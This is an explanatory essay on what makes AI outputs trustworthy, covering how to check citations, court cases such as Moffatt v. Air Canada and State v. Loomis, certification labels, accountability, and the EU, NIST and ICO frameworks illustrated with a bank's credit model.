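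Checking everything in a long report would use up most of the time the AI saved, but a reader can learn a lot from a small sample. If half of a report's citations fail to support their statements, three chosen at random will include at least one failure 87.5% of the time. If only 10% fail, three checks will find a failure 27% of the time. A failure is a good reason to distrust the rest of the report, but three successes are weak evidence in its favour. It makes sense to start with the statement that would do most harm if it were wrong, look for the exact fact on the cited page, and then search for a source the AI didn't choose.

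Designers can make sources easier to check by placing the relevant passage next to the statement. People often read the passages in *Show me the evidence* but rarely click on links, which suggests that this placement helps, although the tasks differed in other ways. Designers can also mark statements that have no source, so that readers don't mistake a nearby link for support.

Some models can already supply exact quotations, which software can check against the source. *Verifiable by Construction* (September 2026) measured the share of clinical claims that came with a quotation that passed this check. It was 100% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 98% for both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, but only 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 34% for GPT-4.1 mini. A genuine quotation leaves the reader far less to check than a link to a whole page.

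A genuine quotation can still mislead. One claim in the fact-checking experiment was that a windmill might never generate as much energy as it took to build. The claim came from an internet meme that quoted a real passage, but in the passage it applied only to badly placed windmills. According to the same passage, a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less.

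## Who answers for the output, and how do frameworks combine the parts?

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims made after the trip. When Moffatt claimed the reduction, Air Canada refused and pointed to that page.

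In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. Air Canada had suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. To get his money back, Moffatt needed someone who was obliged to pay, and an explanation of how the chatbot had arrived at 90 days would not have given him that.

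A loan officer who "trusts the AI" may be trusting the model to predict repayment, the vendor to have tested it honestly, or his own bank to correct mistakes. Each kind of trust requires different evidence. Manzini and colleagues, whose work Baltes and colleagues review, similarly say that users of an AI assistant need evidence about its design, the developer's practices and oversight by outside bodies.

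### Can anyone trust a machine?

Many philosophers would say that nobody can trust the model itself. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a chair. A person relies on it not to collapse and will get hurt if it does, but most people who write about trust would deny that she trusts it.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies this distinction to AI. On Ryan's account, someone who trusts another party is confident that it will do something, believes it is competent, is vulnerable to what it does, could feel betrayed by it, and thinks it acts out of goodwill or a sense of what it ought to do. AI can meet the first three conditions but not the last two, because it has no feelings and nobody can hold it responsible. Some theories of trust require only the first three, but Ryan thinks these theories describe reliance.

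In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI" that applied the word to the technology as well as to the people and organisations around it. Ryan's practical objection is that calling the technology trustworthy diverts responsibility from those who develop and use it. Baltes and colleagues report that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense, complained that companies had been heavily involved in designing the guidelines, and said they would use the idea for "ethics washing", or looking ethical for show.

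Lewis and Marsh (2022), in *What is it like to trust a rock?*, reply that this argument may miss the point. People are already deciding whether to trust AI, whatever philosophers think of the word, so it would be more useful to help them decide well. *Keep Trusting* defends the term "trustworthy AI" by treating trust in AI and trust between people as two notions with a common core. Ryan had considered a similar idea, "quasi trust", and rejected it as misplaced trust that can deceive people about what AI can do.

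Much of this dispute is about what "trust" means. If it means being willing to depend on something when something is at risk, an officer can trust a model, and this does not imply that the model could betray the officer. The worry about blame is more serious, but it would remain even if people stopped using the word. Air Canada's defence did not depend on anyone calling the chatbot trustworthy, and it failed because a tribunal had the power to make the airline pay.

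### Trust in the people who built it

People often judge a system by its maker. In *eRollin' On Green*, Cech and Wagner (2019) studied a tool that showed residents of a new district in Vienna their individual carbon footprints. Residents had helped a local research laboratory create it. According to Atf and Lewis, participants appreciated the explanations of the data sources, the calculations and their limits, but the explanations hardly affected whether they intended to use the tool. They trusted it mainly because they believed researchers had built it rather than a for-profit company.

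That is a sensible reason to trust the researchers' motives. A firm that rents out electric scooters would gain from understating the scooters' emissions, and a university laboratory probably wouldn't. But honest researchers can still use a wrong emissions figure, and trust based on who they are would stay the same if they did. Helping with the design may also have raised the residents' trust, and a single case study in one district cannot separate the two influences.

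Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", which means presenting selected information so that people will trust a system, from "trust empowerment", which means giving people everything relevant and letting them decide. A bank that prints "developed with university scientists" on its letters is practicing trust enforcement. It would be practicing trust empowerment if it published what the scientists tested and which faults they found.

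### Do certification labels help?

Few borrowers can investigate the maker of a credit model, so somebody else has to do it and report the result in a form they can use, such as a certification label. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people about a Swiss label and then surveyed 302 others. Survey participants rated AI systems in one high-stakes setting, such as loan approval, and one low-stakes setting, such as music recommendation. They then learned about the label and rated the same uses again for a system that had it.

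| Mean rating out of 100 | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

Scharowski concludes in his thesis that labels can increase warranted trust, but the survey shows only that they increase trust. All participants gave their first ratings without the label and their second with it, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. More importantly, trust that comes from a label is warranted only if bad systems cannot get one, and the survey could not test this because its systems were imaginary and none was better or worse than another.

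The Swiss label has 35 criteria, covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Interviewees noticed that it had no measure of performance such as accuracy, so a loan officer could not learn from it how often the model is right. Scharowski also points to the CE mark, which is supposed to show that a product meets European standards, but which some manufacturers have put on products that do not meet them.

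Other experiments conflict on whether labels work at all. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which labels raised both trust and the intention to use AI, and raised them further when they listed the principles behind the certificate. The first experiment had a proper comparison group, though its 128 participants were recruited through social media and direct messages. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), which concerns automated investment advice, lists further studies that found no effect. It also describes a proposed "tipping point" of trustworthiness above which a label adds nothing, which would mean that labels do most for weaker systems.

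The finding by Wischnewski and colleagues shifts the question from who makes the model to who issues the label. People interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) disagreed about who that should be. One wanted a central body so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label", while others valued being able to run the checks themselves.

Labels can also reduce trust in systems that lack them. In one experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, seeing a labelled system made people trust an unlabelled one less. This could disadvantage a small developer that has an excellent model but can't afford a certificate. A label can also backfire. OwnYourAI, a company that advises businesses on AI, summarises research in which trust fell more sharply when a certified system proved unreliable than when an uncertified one did. That would be a healthy reaction, but it requires people to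 see the failures.

### What accountability adds

Jacovi and colleagues listed the kinds of explanation that could help meet each of the European expert group's requirements. They listed none for a high level of accuracy. Under accountability, they listed none for making a system auditable, for reporting the harm it does, or for redress.

The woman with the loan letter shows why. Suppose the missed payment that counted against her belongs to another customer. A faithful explanation tells her that the payment mattered. To get a fair decision, she also needs:

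- A named party who has to answer. Otherwise the bank can send her to the firm that sold the model, which can send her to the credit bureau.
- A right of appeal to a person who can look at her bank statements and overrule the model.
- Somebody with the power to correct the bureau's record as well as her own decision, since the next lender will see the same false entry.
- An independent audit that looks for other people with the same problem, most of whom will never complain.

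She also needs the explanation, because she can hardly dispute a missed payment if she doesn't know that it counted. But appeals cannot make up for a poor model. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the bank refused 140 people, 95 of whom would have repaid. If one in ten of those 95 appeals and the bank overturns half of the refusals it reviews, about five people get their loans and 90 do not. An appeal works well for correcting a false fact in one file, but if the fault lies in the model, somebody has to examine many decisions together.

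Outsiders often lack the access to check AI developers' claims. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue that competition tempts developers to misrepresent how well their systems perform or to overstate their commitment to responsible AI. Restrictions on outside access make this easier, and companies commonly justify them by citing trade secrets, privacy and security. These reasons can be genuine, but a company with something to hide would give the same ones.

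### State v. Loomis

A Wisconsin criminal case shows what happens when a person can appeal a decision but nobody can examine the model. In 2013, police linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from an officer. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, the tool in the dispute over error rates for black and white defendants. It rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison.

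Loomis appealed. He could see his scores and check the answers about his history that had gone into them, but he could not see how COMPAS weighed those answers, because its maker, Northpointe, treated the weighting as a trade secret. He argued that he therefore could not challenge the scores' accuracy, that the scores described groups and not him, and that COMPAS improperly factored in his sex.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that contains the scores must warn the judge that the method is secret, that Wisconsin had not completed a study of how well it worked on its own population, and that some studies had questioned its treatment of minority offenders.

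So the case had a responsible person, the judge, who gave reasons in public and whose decision a higher court reviewed. That court could ask whether the judge had other grounds for the sentence, but it could not find out whether the score was any good. According to a separate opinion by Justice Shirley Abrahamson, its justices repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers, yet the court had turned down Northpointe's request to submit a brief.

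The warnings are the weakest part of the ruling. A judge learns from them that the score may be inaccurate or biased, but not by how much or in which direction, so she cannot adjust for it. A local test of the tool or a sworn expert whom Loomis's lawyer could question would have helped her more. Disclosing the weights would have settled the dispute over whether Loomis's sex raised his scores, but it would not have shown how often people with his scores reoffended.

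### Three frameworks

Several public bodies have tried to put all these parts into one list. The European expert group set out seven requirements in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named seven characteristics of trustworthy systems in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, describes six types of explanation in the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*

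| Part | EU expert group | NIST | ICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Transparency | Explainable and interpretable | Rationale explanation |
| Accuracy | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable | Safety and performance explanation |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Fairness explanation |
| Data and provenance | Privacy and data governance | No separate heading; provenance comes under "accountable and transparent" | Data explanation |
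| Who answers | Accountability; human agency and oversight | Accountable and transparent | Responsibility explanation |
| Other matters | Societal and environmental well-being | Safe; secure and resilient; privacy-enhanced | Impact explanation |

The three lists agree on the main parts, and each includes the reasons for an output as one item among several. They differ in their requirements for each part. NIST treats validity and reliability as necessary for trustworthiness and as the base for the other characteristics. This fits the evidence better than a flat list does, because a model that cannot predict repayment is not useful even if it is fair and well explained.

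The ICO uses the word "explanation" much more broadly than most researchers do. It would count the bank's three factors as only one of six types, the rationale explanation. The other five cover, among other things, what data the bank used, what it did to make the system accurate, and whom to contact for a human review. If explanations include all of that, the claim that they make outputs trustworthy becomes much more plausible, but only because the word now covers most of the other evidence.

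The ICO also separates explanations of a particular outcome from explanations of process, which describe how an organisation designed and ran its system. A process explanation can be accurate without showing that the process worked. An applicant who reads "We checked our training data for bias" learns little about her chances unless the organisation also reports results, such as "We wrongly refused 6% of good applicants in one group and 5% in the other."

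The guidance on appeals is more practical. The organisation should say how to request a review, how long it will take, what the reviewer will consider and how she will present her decision. Applicants should be able to contact the responsible team directly, though the organisation does not have to name an individual.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns part of this into law. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so it would cover the bank's model if the bank lent in the EU.

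- Data. The developer must use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and must examine them for bias.
- Transparency. The developer must give the bank instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known limits and how to interpret its outputs.
- Oversight. The bank must assign competent people who can override the system. The system's design must help them to understand its limits and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much.
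- Explanation. A person whom a decision significantly and adversely affects can ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision.

Under the Act, the bank receives the model's accuracy figures, while the applicant is entitled to an explanation of the decision about her. She could therefore receive everything she is owed and still not know how often the model is wrong about people like her. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. It also lets the developer of a credit model assess its own compliance, so it does not guarantee the independent audit that the bank's customers would need.

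Most of this does not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

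European data protection law already gives borrowers some rights. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If a company claims that the answer is a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

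The word "actually" means this requires a faithful explanation. A list of factors from LIME that left out the comparison website would not meet that requirement, even if the letter was clear. The trade secret procedure also offers more than Loomis got, because someone other than the company decides whether the secret is worth keeping.

### Ethnicity data and privacy

None of the frameworks can prevent the parts from conflicting. Suppose the bank wants to check whether its model treats ethnic groups equally. It needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which is sensitive information they may not want a lender to hold. If the bank doesn't ask, it protects their privacy but cannot make the comparison.

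Asking only a few people is a poor compromise. If the bank has 20 records from one group and approved 10 of those applicants, the true approval rate could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. With 400 records and 200 approvals, it would be between about 45% and 55%. In a smaller ethnic group, a larger share of members must therefore give up some privacy to make the test useful. Results from a voluntary question may also be misleading, because the people who most fear discrimination have the most reason not to answer.

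Laws differ on when companies may collect or use data about race and ethnicity. US rules have long required mortgage lenders to collect this data from applicants, but generally forbid lenders to ask for it for other personal loans. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, let developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if this was strictly necessary and other data, such as artificial records, would not work. Developers had to restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards.

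The bank can reduce the conflict by keeping ethnicity in a separate file that neither the model nor the loan officers can see. An outside auditor links the two files, calculates approval and error rates for each ethnic group, and gives the bank only those figures. The applicant still has to trust the auditor, and a thief could still steal the file. But the bank can guard against theft, and the audit gives it a test that it could not otherwise run.

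### Detailed reasons and gaming

A second conflict arises when people use an explanation to get round the model. Suppose the bank refuses everyone who applies through a comparison website and approves everyone else. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 come through the website, and 60 of them would default. The other 800 apply directly, and 40 of them default.

The bank then tells people the real reason for their refusals, which makes its model less accurate. The next year, 150 of the 200 website users apply directly instead. If they are as risky as the rest, 45 of them default, and the bank's total rises from 40 defaults to 85.

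However, the other 105 people who switched repay their loans, and the old policy would have refused all of them. The switching looks like gaming to the bank, but it has also corrected many of the bank's mistakes. Whether the bank gains overall depends on how much it earns from the 105 good loans and loses on the 45 bad ones.

The effect of disclosure also depends on the factor. Applying directly doesn't change a person's ability to repay. Paying down a credit card might improve it, so disclosing that heavy borrowing counts against applicants may make some of them better risks. The factors a bank most wants to keep secret are those that people can change without changing their risk, and these are often the hardest to justify to someone the bank has refused. The case for secrecy is stronger in fraud detection, because a full list of warning signs would mostly help criminals.

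A sensible approach is to give each applicant the real reasons for the decision in her case and give an auditor the exact weights and cut-offs. Applicants would then know enough to challenge a mistake, but comparison websites could still collect thousands of letters and work out the weights and cut-offs.

### Why a good average can hide a failure

Organisations that use such lists are often tempted to add up the scores. Suppose an assessor rates two credit models out of 100 on each part.

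| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 95 | 75 |
| Accuracy | 95 | 75 |
| Fairness | 95 | 75 |
| Data quality and provenance | 15 | 75 |
| Accountability | 95 | 75 |
| Average | 79 | 75 |

Model A wins on average, but its data score of 15 means the records are probably full of mistakes, so the accuracy and fairness scores based on them may be worthless. Some scores are evidence for others, so they can't be treated as separate quantities that make up for one another.

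There is also a moral reason not to let strength in one part offset weakness in another. A bank cannot excuse refusing good applicants from one ethnic group by pointing out how clearly it explained the refusals. The people who benefit from the clear letters may not be the people harmed, and an applicant who was unfairly refused but got a clear letter would still rather have the loan.

It makes more sense to set a minimum for each part and compare only the models that meet all of them. Above those minimums, a bank could reasonably accept a little less accuracy for much better explanations. The minimums should depend on the use. People don't need a right to appeal music recommendations, and a mathematician can accept a computer-checked proof without knowing what data the model learned from.

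An assurance case, or safety case when the concern is safety, organises such minimums. Engineers have long used these documents for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. The author states a main claim about a system in a particular use, breaks it into smaller claims that must all hold, and gives evidence for each. The bank's main claim might be that it can safely use the model to advise officers on personal loans of up to £10,000 during 2027.

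| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right often enough about these applicants | An outsider's test on recent loans | A recession |
| It does not refuse good applicants from one group much more often | Error rates by ethnicity, sex and age | A group too small to judge |
| The records are sound | A hand check of 1,000 default labels | News that the credit bureau mixed up files |
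| The letters give the real reasons | Changing each factor and running the model again | Letters that fail this test for self-employed people |
| Somebody puts mistakes right | Times and results of appeals | A year in which nobody overturned a refusal |

High accuracy does not support the claim about letters here, so it cannot hide a failure of that claim. The structure also shows how much has to go right. If each of the five claims independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 59%. The last column may be the most useful, because there the bank commits in advance to what would change its mind.

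But an assurance case depends on the honesty of the people who write it. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, and Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that it would have revealed the danger if it had been prepared competently. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the document as paperwork.

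### Does following a framework improve the outputs?

The most common complaint about lists of principles is that they are vague. *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, accepts Luke Munn's argument that AI ethics principles are meaningless or isolated in practice. It adds that such principles serve corporate goals and that complicated social concepts are difficult to turn into technical rules. For example, if a principle requires the bank's model to be "fair", the bank could choose whichever measure of fairness the model already satisfies and truthfully report that it had dealt with the requirement.

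The lists also don't settle conflicts between the qualities they include. As part of accountability, the European group asks developers to acknowledge and evaluate trade-offs, according to Jacovi and colleagues, and NIST recommends balancing the characteristics according to the context. The bank couldn't use either recommendation to decide whether to collect ethnicity data. But a single rule for every system would be worse, because privacy and accuracy matter to different degrees in a cancer clinic and a music app. A framework can reasonably require the bank to record what it chose, who made the choice and which applicants lose by it, so that those applicants have something specific to dispute.

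New York City's requirement is narrower and more definite. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. This discretion is a serious weakness because, when a report is missing, outsiders cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

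Enforcement has also been weak. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Even an employer that fully complies with the law only has to publish its figures, and does not have to change a tool that favours one group.

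There is much less evidence on whether following a framework makes outputs more accurate or fairer, which matters most. The experiments with labels measured trust and intentions. Researchers cannot learn the answer from the EU AI Act's main duties before December 2027. To find out, they would have to compare how many wrong and unfair outputs similar systems produce with and without the framework, and few organisations would let them.

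The best evidence that outside scrutiny can improve a system comes from a single audit. After Obermeyer and colleagues exposed racial bias in a health algorithm, they and its manufacturer removed most of the bias, on one measure, by changing what the algorithm predicted. The researchers had patients' health records as well as the algorithm's scores, and they tested one specific claim. The manufacturer was able and willing to change the product.
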